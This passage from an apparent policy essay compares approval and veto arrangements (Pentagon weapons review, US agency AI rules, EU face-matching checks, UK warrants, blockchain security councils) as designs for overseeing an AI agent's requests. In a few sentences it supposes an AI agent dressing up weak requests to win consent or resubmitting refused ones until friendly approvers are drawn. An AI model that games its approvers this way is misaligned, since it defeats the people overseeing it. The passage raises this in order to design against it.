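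That count is probably a little too low. Congress created these posts by law, so the Secretary can't abolish one because its holder is uncooperative. Congress also split a single office for technology and weapons buying into separate research and acquisition offices. It expected the research office to take risks with new technology and the acquisition office to worry about cost and reliable delivery. If that worked, the two under secretaries have different priorities. But they never sign at the same stage. By the time the acquisition office reviews a system, the department has already paid for its development and may be reluctant to waste that money.

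The vice chairman has a different kind of protection. Officers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and members of the Joint Chiefs may give Congress their own recommendations after informing the Secretary. These rules should help the vice chairman oppose a weapon that couldn't comply with the law of war. They help less when a weapon is lawful but unwise, because an officer who disagrees with a lawful policy normally carries it out.

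Even if the three signatories decided freely, the interest check would come from only one of them. Suppose they differ only in how often they would let a weapon hit the wrong target. The research under secretary accepts one wrong target in 500 engagements, the policy under secretary one in 1,000 and the vice chairman one in 2,000. The other two would never veto a weapon that the vice chairman accepts. The error check may be better, because a policy official, an engineer and an officer know different things. The policy official might notice that an ally forbids the weapon on its territory, and the officer might notice that tired soldiers will leave it switched on.

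### A review with almost no record

A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet had to go through the review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that no part of the department had even tried to put a weapon through it, and takes this as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the review was. Under that version, a weapon's sponsors had to convince the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries that it met 11 additional requirements, with considerable evidence for each.

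The three vetoes may have deterred anyone from seeking approval. But the military may also not have wanted any weapon that fell under the rule, or it may have found the exemptions wide enough. A programme could also avoid the review by keeping an operator who approves each target. This makes the weapon safer if the operator has time to think, but helps very little if the operator approves whatever the screen shows.

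More recent evidence is scarce because the Pentagon keeps it secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review. Outsiders therefore can't see the votes they would need to estimate how independent the signatories are, though a firm could at least read its own approval log.

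The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in a case of "urgent military need", so a weapon needs either three people's approval or one other person's waiver. Suppose, for illustration, that each signatory wrongly approves 10% of the weapons that should fail, independently of the others, and that the deputy secretary is just as fallible. The three together would let through 0.1% of the bad weapons. If one weapon in twenty goes to the deputy secretary instead, the share rises to about 0.6%, and the three count as 2.2 approvers on the logarithm measure. If one in five does, they count as 1.7. These figures assume that the department picks weapons for a waiver at random. If it saved waivers for the weapons it expected someone to refuse, the three would count as little more than one.

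Legislation drafted in Congress would require the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice would create a record that someone outside the department could check, but it wouldn't let Congress veto the waiver.

### Changing the rule itself

The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the department that has to obtain the signatures also decides how many it needs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and to review it every year, so the 2023 list of signatories may not last. The memorandum also calls for weapons policy to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people through whom authority passes.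 A chain of command is meant to make people at different levels act on one set of wishes. That is reasonable for an army, because soldiers under fire can't wait for a committee, but an interest check requires at least two sets of wishes.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop a signature without Congress's consent. The draft would also set criteria for testing and forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, Congress is still negotiating a final version.

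The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. An approver who depends on test results loses much of their ability to catch errors if there is no money to run the tests, even though their signature is still required.

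The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found similar weaknesses further down. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the GAO's October survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed. The ten projects come from more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the results can't be generalised to the whole department. Unlike the senior review, the survey comes from a body that the Secretary doesn't control.

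### The approver outside the chain of command

Until recently, the military's AI suppliers were a possible check from outside the department. A company that refuses to let its model choose targets can in effect block that use, at least until the Pentagon finds another supplier. Trump's memorandum aims to remove this check by telling agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. Agencies must also cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

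The government has a serious argument here. Voters didn't elect the suppliers, and a company that could switch off a system during a battle might get soldiers killed. But the suppliers were unusual among the approvers because the Secretary couldn't appoint or dismiss them, and the memorandum doesn't replace them with other outsiders.

The point at which a person has to act may be changing too. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

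If the practice did change, vetoes would work differently. A strike that needs approval can't start until the approver agrees, so a distracted or undecided approver prevents it. A strike that a person only monitors goes ahead unless that person intervenes in time. Adding approvers makes a strike harder to start, but adding monitors makes it easier to stop only if each of them can stop it alone.

Approval rules can also make refusing a request more awkward than approving it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September to speed up approvals of equipment for countering enemy drones. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and the rejection goes to a joint task force. If an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's office. Commanders must weigh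 the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment, which is fair, since people can die when a defence against drones is missing as well as when it is faulty.

Requiring written reasons for a refusal can improve it, because the approver has to come up with some. But the Secretary's office can also use those reasons to see which approvers are slow. This gives approvers who have doubts, and whose careers depend on that office, another incentive to sign.

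The same memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves months when the first review was good. But if the Army's reviewers miss a flaw, the Navy's reviewers no longer get a chance to catch it.

### Reviewers inside civilian agencies

Civilian agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Large agencies must have an AI governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or an official of similar rank. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test the system and write an assessment of its effects, which includes an independent review within the agency.

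"Independent" has a narrow meaning in that rule, because the reviewer and the project team work for the same agency head. A reviewer from another office may well catch a mistake that the team has stopped seeing. Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that flags claims as suspicious. If the model confuses people who share a surname, the reviewer could find the error quickly. If instead the model is accurate but set to flag almost everybody because the agency head wants to pay fewer claims, the reviewer has to object to the boss's policy.

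The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum safeguards for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why following them would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical work, and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. That office is outside the agency, although the president controls both. The chief AI officer's job includes promoting the use of AI, which gives the officer a reason to want waivers.

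The Department of Homeland Security went further in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. The directive still forbids officials to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, a search or a denial of benefits, but the new text appears to let the officer waive this too, unless a law, regulation or government-wide policy prevents it. The officer must coordinate with other officials and document the reasons, but MeriTalk mentions no one whose consent the officer needs, so one person can approve an exception regardless of how many sit on the governance board.

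The department also narrowed the cases in which a human must oversee the system. The previous version covered all AI used for significant or final agency decisions, while the new one covers only high-impact uses. Coverage therefore depends largely on who decides whether an output was a "principal basis" for a decision or one of several things an officer looked at.

### Two people to confirm a face

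Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

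The article requires the two people to check the match "separately", so the second person has to look at the match itself and not just at the first person's answer. It requires no other kind of independence. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, states that the two people may come from the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator. A sergeant and a constable on the same shift would qualify, even if the sergeant writes the constable's annual appraisal.

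This makes sense if the aim is to catch wrong matches, the danger the recital mentions. But two colleagues are likely to make the same mistake. A system that searches millions of faces will tend to pick out the stranger who looks most like the suspect, so both checkers see two very similar photographs that the computer has already matched.

The recital also suggests that it may be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. A log can show that two people pressed a button, but it can't easily show whether the second asked the first what to press. The Sydney nurses, whose hospital also required independent checks, nearly always shared some details beforehand.

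The two-person rule doesn't stop a police force from using accurate matches to identify everyone at a demonstration, because both checkers would correctly confirm the matches. Other parts of the Act restrict such uses. The rule also doesn't apply yet. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this type, according to The National Law Review.

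### A minister and a judge

British surveillance law requires different kinds of approver. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must first decide that a warrant to intercept someone's communications is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge, then has to approve that decision. This "double lock" was a compromise. David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, had proposed moving the power from ministers to judges, but the government wanted to keep ministers involved because they answer to Parliament.

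The prime minister appoints the commissioners, but only on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the UK's senior judges. Removing one takes a vote in both Houses of Parliament, except in special cases such as a prison sentence or bankruptcy. If a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to reconsider it, but can't overrule that decision. A minister therefore has few of the powers over a commissioner that a US defense secretary has over an under secretary, and it takes at least two controllers to approve a warrant.

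The second lock, the commissioner's review, is a weaker check than the first. A commissioner applies the principles that courts use to review official decisions, and so mainly considers whether the minister had good enough reasons, with particular care for privacy. A commissioner who would personally have refused a warrant may still have to approve it. In Tsebelis's terms, the law widens the range of proposals that the commissioner accepts, whatever the commissioner's own ideal point. Critics have called the arrangement a rubber stamp for this reason. A minister can also bypass the commissioner for a short time by issuing an urgent warrant, which the commissioner must then decide on within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses.

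Commissioners refuse very few warrants, but the low refusal rate doesn't show whether they have been absorbed, because a strict commissioner and a lax one can have the same rate. Suppose officials want 1,000 warrants a year, 40 of them unjustified. If they expect a strict commissioner, they might drop 38 of the 40 and submit 962 requests, and the commissioner refuses the other two. If they expect a lax one, they might submit all 1,000, and the commissioner refuses two of the 40. The refusal rate is about 0.2% in both cases, but the strict commissioner has kept out all 40 unjustified warrants and the lax one only two.

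As with a firm's approval log, telling these cases apart requires a record of the requests that officials withdrew or narrowed. An outside lawyer could also review a sample of approved warrants and count how many should have been denied.

### Numbers and separation

| Rule | Who must consent | What the rule requires to separate them | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Three officials at each of two stages | Different offices in one department | The deputy secretary's waiver |
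| M-25-21 | The agency, after an internal review | A review that is independent but within the agency | The chief AI officer's waiver |
| Article 14(5) | Two people | Separate checks, possibly by colleagues | Exemptions for police, border, migration and asylum work |
| UK double lock | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Different branches of the state, with protection from dismissal | Urgent warrants, for up to three working days |

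Article 14(5) and Directive 3000.09 require a certain number of approvers. M-25-21 requires a modest degree of separation but doesn't clearly give the reviewer a veto. Only the double lock requires a second approver whom the first can't command or remove. Its two approvers therefore have two separate controllers, while the four in the Pentagon's review under Directive 3000.09 share one.

The British rule could draw on an existing profession of senior judges with secure careers and a habit of ruling against ministers, an advantage that an agency buying software lacks. It also covers only a few thousand warrants a year. A police force whose cameras produce a few thousand matches a week could find two officers to check each one, but not two officers and a judge.

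## What makes approvers more independent, and what does it cost?

A British minister can neither choose nor dismiss the judge who reviews a surveillance warrant. Few organisations can recruit a senior judge, but most could copy parts of the arrangement, such as having someone other than the person seeking approval appoint the approver. Each part has a drawback, and giving a veto to the wrong person can make decisions worse.

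### Which way a second approver should lean

Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, model when a veto player improves decisions instead of just blocking them. Each proposal has a position on a line, which people disagree about, and a quality that everyone values equally, such as low cost or thorough testing. Someone with ideal point *x* rates a proposal with position *y* and quality *q* at *q* − (*x* − *y*)². The proposer bears the burden of producing quality and adds only enough to get the proposal through.

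Suppose a firm's owner has an ideal point of 0, and the sales director who makes the proposals has one of 6. Each unit of quality costs the director 2. If only the owner has to agree, the director does best by proposing position 3 with a quality of 9. The owner rates this at 9 for quality minus 9 for the squared distance, which is 0, the same as position 0 with no quality. The director has therefore used the whole improvement to get a more favourable position.

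Now a finance officer gets a veto. If the officer's ideal is −2, on the opposite side of the owner from the director, the director's best offer becomes position 2 with a quality of 12. The officer barely accepts it, but the owner rates it at 12 − 4 = 8.

If the officer's ideal is 2 instead, the officer will accept any move towards the director that the owner accepts, so the director faces no new obstacle. But the officer can now stop the owner from reversing an old decision. If the present position is 2, the owner wants to go back to 0 but can't. The owner dislikes the present position enough to accept position 3 with a quality of 5, a combination the owner rates at −4.

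Hirsch and Shotts prove that a veto player who leans the proposer's way never makes the decision-maker better off. One who leans the other way may help, if the proposer is able and keen enough to improve the offer. If quality cost the director 10 a unit and the present position were −1, the director would propose nothing, and the officer at −2 would still stop the owner from returning to 0. In *Veto Players and Policy Development* (2023), Hirsch and Shotts study a later version with two rival proposers. They find that very extreme veto players end all new proposals, very moderate ones dampen the competition, and those in between can bring about better offers.

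The model assumes that everyone can see how good a proposal is. An AI agent that could make a weak request look thorough might win the officer's consent without improving the request. The results are also mathematical, and it is unclear how often real proposers answer a sceptic with better work.

For the five-person board, the model favours an outsider who is more cautious than the people who want the agent to spend more.

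### An outsider whose consent is needed

The most detailed working rule on outside approvers comes from blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. A rollup is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and records the results there. Anyone who can change a rollup's software could steal its users' money. Many rollups therefore require changes to be signed by a security council, a group of people and firms that each hold an electronic key.

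L2BEAT, a monitoring site, grades rollups from Stage 0 (controlled by a company) to Stage 2 (controlled by code). L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a Stage 1 council to have at least eight members and a threshold of at least 75%. L2BEAT counts an organisation that holds several keys as one member. It asks for members from different companies and countries but currently doesn't specify how many must be outsiders.

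Base's *Security Council*, which describes the council of a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, requires that enough members come from outside the operator to block approval. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* puts the outside share at 26% or more. These requirements match when 75% of members must approve. On a council of eight, six must approve, so three can block, and 26% of eight rounds up to three. On a council of twelve, nine must approve, so four can block, and 26% of twelve rounds up to four. With only 25% outsiders, the operator's people could approve a change alone.

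Base easily meets the requirement formally, since Coinbase is one of twelve members and nine must approve. But according to Base's own descriptions in February 2026, ten of the other eleven had some tie to Base or Coinbase. Several run businesses on Base, one is a former Coinbase lawyer, and one helped build Base. If all ten voted with Coinbase, they would have eleven votes. Assuming they would is too pessimistic for some decisions, because a lending business on Base would lose its customers if an upgrade stole their money. The same business might be a poorer check on a change that favoured established businesses over newcomers.

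Celo, another rollup, requires signatures from two groups, one controlled by its developer and the other made up of outsiders. Six of the eight members in each group must sign, so the developer can't outvote the outsiders. One of the outside seats belongs to L2BEAT, which also grades Celo.

A second group of approvers adds no independent check if it has the same members as the first. The rollup Arbitrum had one council that could make urgent changes with nine of twelve signatures and another that could make slower changes with seven. The first council was supposed to stop bad changes by the second, but both had the same twelve members. If seven members approved a bad change, the other five could not supply the nine signatures needed to stop it. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), a proposal to the token holders who govern the rollup, raised the lower threshold to nine.

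Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) that council members could still collude, or be coerced or hacked in the same way, and called the outsider requirement "far from perfect" as a protection. A firm also can't be sure who is an outsider. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* points out that checking a member's identity doesn't rule out that the member is acting for somebody else.

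### Who fills the seat and who can empty it

The simplest way to keep one person from choosing every approver is to have different people appoint to different seats. If one person must appoint everyone, a rule can limit the choice, as the party-balance caps on US commissions do. Sceptics expected presidents to get round the caps by choosing sympathetic members of the other party.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, found that partisan balance rules make a difference. Appointees from the opposing party have become more likely to share their own party's views than the president's, so these agencies have become more divided. In his first term, for example, President Trump nominated Richard Glick to the energy commission. Glick was a lawyer for Senate Democrats and had a long record of donating to their party (Feinstein and Hemel, *Partisan Balance Requirements From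 Carter to Obama (and Trump)*).

According to *Partisan Balance With Bite*, party-balance rules work because party membership has become a better guide to a person's views. That depends on American parties having moved apart, and a firm may have no label that predicts opinions as well. Working in another department probably doesn't. The study also concerns appointees' views, which are not the same as their votes once a president can dismiss them at will. Someone also has to enforce the rules, which did not happen on some state commissions in Nebraska, according to Common Cause's *‘Partisan balance’ requirements on state commissions ignored, sidestepped*.

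A fixed term protects an approver from dismissal, but if the term is renewable, the approver still has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1*, the founding rules for another rollup's council, gives elected members 12-month terms with no limit on how many they can serve. A single long term would remove that incentive, but it would also keep a careless approver in place. Optimism handles part of that problem by automatically removing members who fail to prove that they still have their key, regardless of how they vote.

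Terms of office don't protect approvers if the organisation can abolish the whole board. The rollup Scroll had a council of twelve that included audit firms and independent experts, but Scroll's development team decided to remove the council. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) argues that the token holders should have voted on this, with a delay of at least 30 days instead of the usual seven.

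Rotation and elections make it harder for an operator to build up a loyal group. Arbitrum's token holders elect half of its council every six months. L2BEAT reports that the operator can't count on any member to sign automatically, while Celo, whose members don't stand for election or rotate on a schedule, lacks this protection. L2BEAT is an experienced observer, but its judgement doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Elections also make the approvers' independence depend on the voters, because someone who owns enough tokens can choose the approvers.

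Choosing approvers at random stops a requester from picking friendly ones. If a firm draws two approvers from a pool of 20 that includes two friends of the sales director, the chance of drawing both friends is 1 in 190. Unlike Schikora's officials, an approver who does a favour also can't expect to meet the same requester again. But if 16 of the 20 are on the director's side, both approvers will be on that side 63% of the time. The firm must also refuse to redraw approvers for a request that has already failed, since an AI agent could easily resubmit it 190 times.

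Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lot, which can make the members independent of a company but doesn't give them a veto. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that Meta has piloted such assemblies, and warn that companies may keep contentious matters off the agenda and remain free to reject the recommendations.

### Separate briefings, first votes and published ties

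Approvers who rely on the proposer's summary can share its mistakes, as in the example of five approvers with one AI-written briefing. Most members of Arbitrum's council check changes with their own software. Scroll's team gave its council checking tools and step-by-step guides, which made checking faster and, in L2BEAT's opinion, led more members to do it. Sharing the guides did no harm there because members didn't trust them. Members often found errors in the guides, and once found a mistake in permissions that forced the team to correct the change itself.

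Recording each vote before any discussion isn't enough, since Schikora's officials made their first choices separately and many still gave in. An organisation could let approvers talk, since one may know something the other doesn't, but require a written reason for changing a "no" to a "yes". Approvers who confer before voting, as the Sydney nurses did, would defeat this rule.

Publishing approvers' ties lets outsiders judge their independence. L2BEAT requires councils to disclose their members but accepts pseudonyms, which don't identify a signer's employer. Base names the firms on its council but withholds the names of the people who sign for them, to protect them from attackers. Both practices prevent outsiders from checking whether a signer used to work for the operator.

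Approvers can easily avoid a record of refusals by not voting. On Arbitrum's council, anyone can see who voted, but a missing vote could mean that a member objected or was on holiday. Published votes also help a briber confirm that an approver kept a bargain, which is one reason elections use secret ballots. Publishing ties at once and individual votes some months later would make bribery slightly harder, though a briber could wait to pay until the votes were published.

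### What independence costs

Outside approvers who review carefully are slow to act. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's council typically takes more than 24 hours to act even in an emergency, and that changes made through the normal process take about 17 days. An attacker could also manufacture an emergency to rush the members into approving something harmful. L2BEAT therefore recommends leaving the power to pause with the operator, which can act at once, and giving the pause an expiry date.

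Optimism's foundation can stop the network alone, but the pause ends after six months, and the council can lift it earlier. An AI agent could have a similar arrangement, in which any one approver can stop it and only the full board can restart it. An approver could still abuse this power, for example by halting a rival department's work until that department offers something in return. *Veto Institutions, Hostage‐Taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2024) models this kind of hold-up in a setting where some projects benefit both parties and others benefit one at the other's expense.

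Independent approvers may also fail to agree. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council answer to different governments and can't be dismissed, so they are about as independent as approvers get. Russia, and the Soviet Union before it, have blocked 162 resolutions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council*. However, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010) argues that having more parties with a veto can help reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of it.

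Outsiders also tend to know less. Under its original charter, Optimism's council normally checks only that token holders have approved a change, not whether the code is good. That makes it easier to find members but leaves others to look for errors. Arbitrum's voters now mainly choose people who can check the code themselves, which is part of the reason its council is slow. A firm could pay for an outsider's training or technical help, but an outsider who depends on the firm for either is no longer fully independent.

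An outside approver can be bribed to do nothing as well as to consent. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how Optimism's foundation could, in theory, have stolen the network's funds by switching off the automatic checks, submitting a false record of who owned what, and waiting seven days. The council could have reversed the record with ten of its thirteen votes, so the foundation would have needed to bribe only four members to do nothing. If reversal had required all thirteen votes, one bribe would have been enough. A high threshold therefore protects users when an action needs the council's approval, but puts them at risk when the council must vote to stop it.

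L2BEAT tightened its Stage 1 rules in response. Its *Stage 1 requirements update* then proposed that a rollup should stay safe even if its council never acts again. A critic replied that this requirement belongs in a higher stage, because it would nearly erase the difference between the stages. The principle is easier to apply to an AI agent. If no approver answers, the agent should not act, so bribing approvers to stay silent gains nothing.

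### Should approvers share a commitment to safety?

Approvers can all want an AI system to be safe and still provide an interest check, as long as they don't share the proposer's interest. Two outsiders who both want a limit of $30,000 make each other redundant under the absorption rule, but neither is redundant on a board whose other members want $60,000 or more. They can still catch each other's mistakes. Sharing the public's interest therefore does little to weaken the board, while sharing the proposer's removes the interest check.

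Selection criteria can limit approvers' independence. Base looks for council members with "strong alignment with Base's mission and values". Someone who believes in the mission may refuse an upgrade that conflicts with it, but is less likely to question the mission itself. An AI company would have the same problem if it recruited only people who agreed that its models should be released quickly and safely.

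People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it requires. Cohen and Suzor make this point about the "public interest", which appears in the mission statements of leading AI companies. They argue that people outside a company need ways to challenge its decisions, and that these depend on being able to organise, a separation of powers and independent information. A firm could learn more about a candidate by asking which of several past decisions they would have blocked than by asking whether they care about safety.

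### The five-person board with two remedies

Suppose the firm replaces the insider who wants 62 with a second outsider, who wants 35 and is appointed by a different organisation. It also gives both outsiders the original documents, while the three insiders keep reading the AI-written briefing. The error rates are the invented ones from the earlier briefing example, and each outsider's misses are then independent of everyone else's.

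| Board | Changes it would accept from a limit of 20 | Fewest controllers who can approve | Harmful requests that get through | Effective number for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original board, all must agree | 20 to 40 | 2 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| Second outsider added, same briefing for all, all must agree | 20 to 40 | 3 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| Second outsider added, outsiders read the originals, all must agree | 20 to 40 | 3 | 0.02% | 3.5 |
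| Second outsider added, outsiders read the originals, four must agree | 20 to 50 | 2 | 0.45% | 2.2 |

The second outsider doesn't narrow the range, because their ideal of 35 lies between those of the first outsider and the insiders. The second outsider helps if the first resigns or sells out. The original board would then accept anything up to 100, but the new one would accept nothing above 50. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors comes from the documents, which take the outsiders time to read and cause the firm some delay.

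Lowering the threshold to four lets the board work when one member is ill, but it also lets through about 23 times as many harmful requests as unanimity does. The insiders then need to win over only one of the two outsiders, presumably whichever is easier to persuade.
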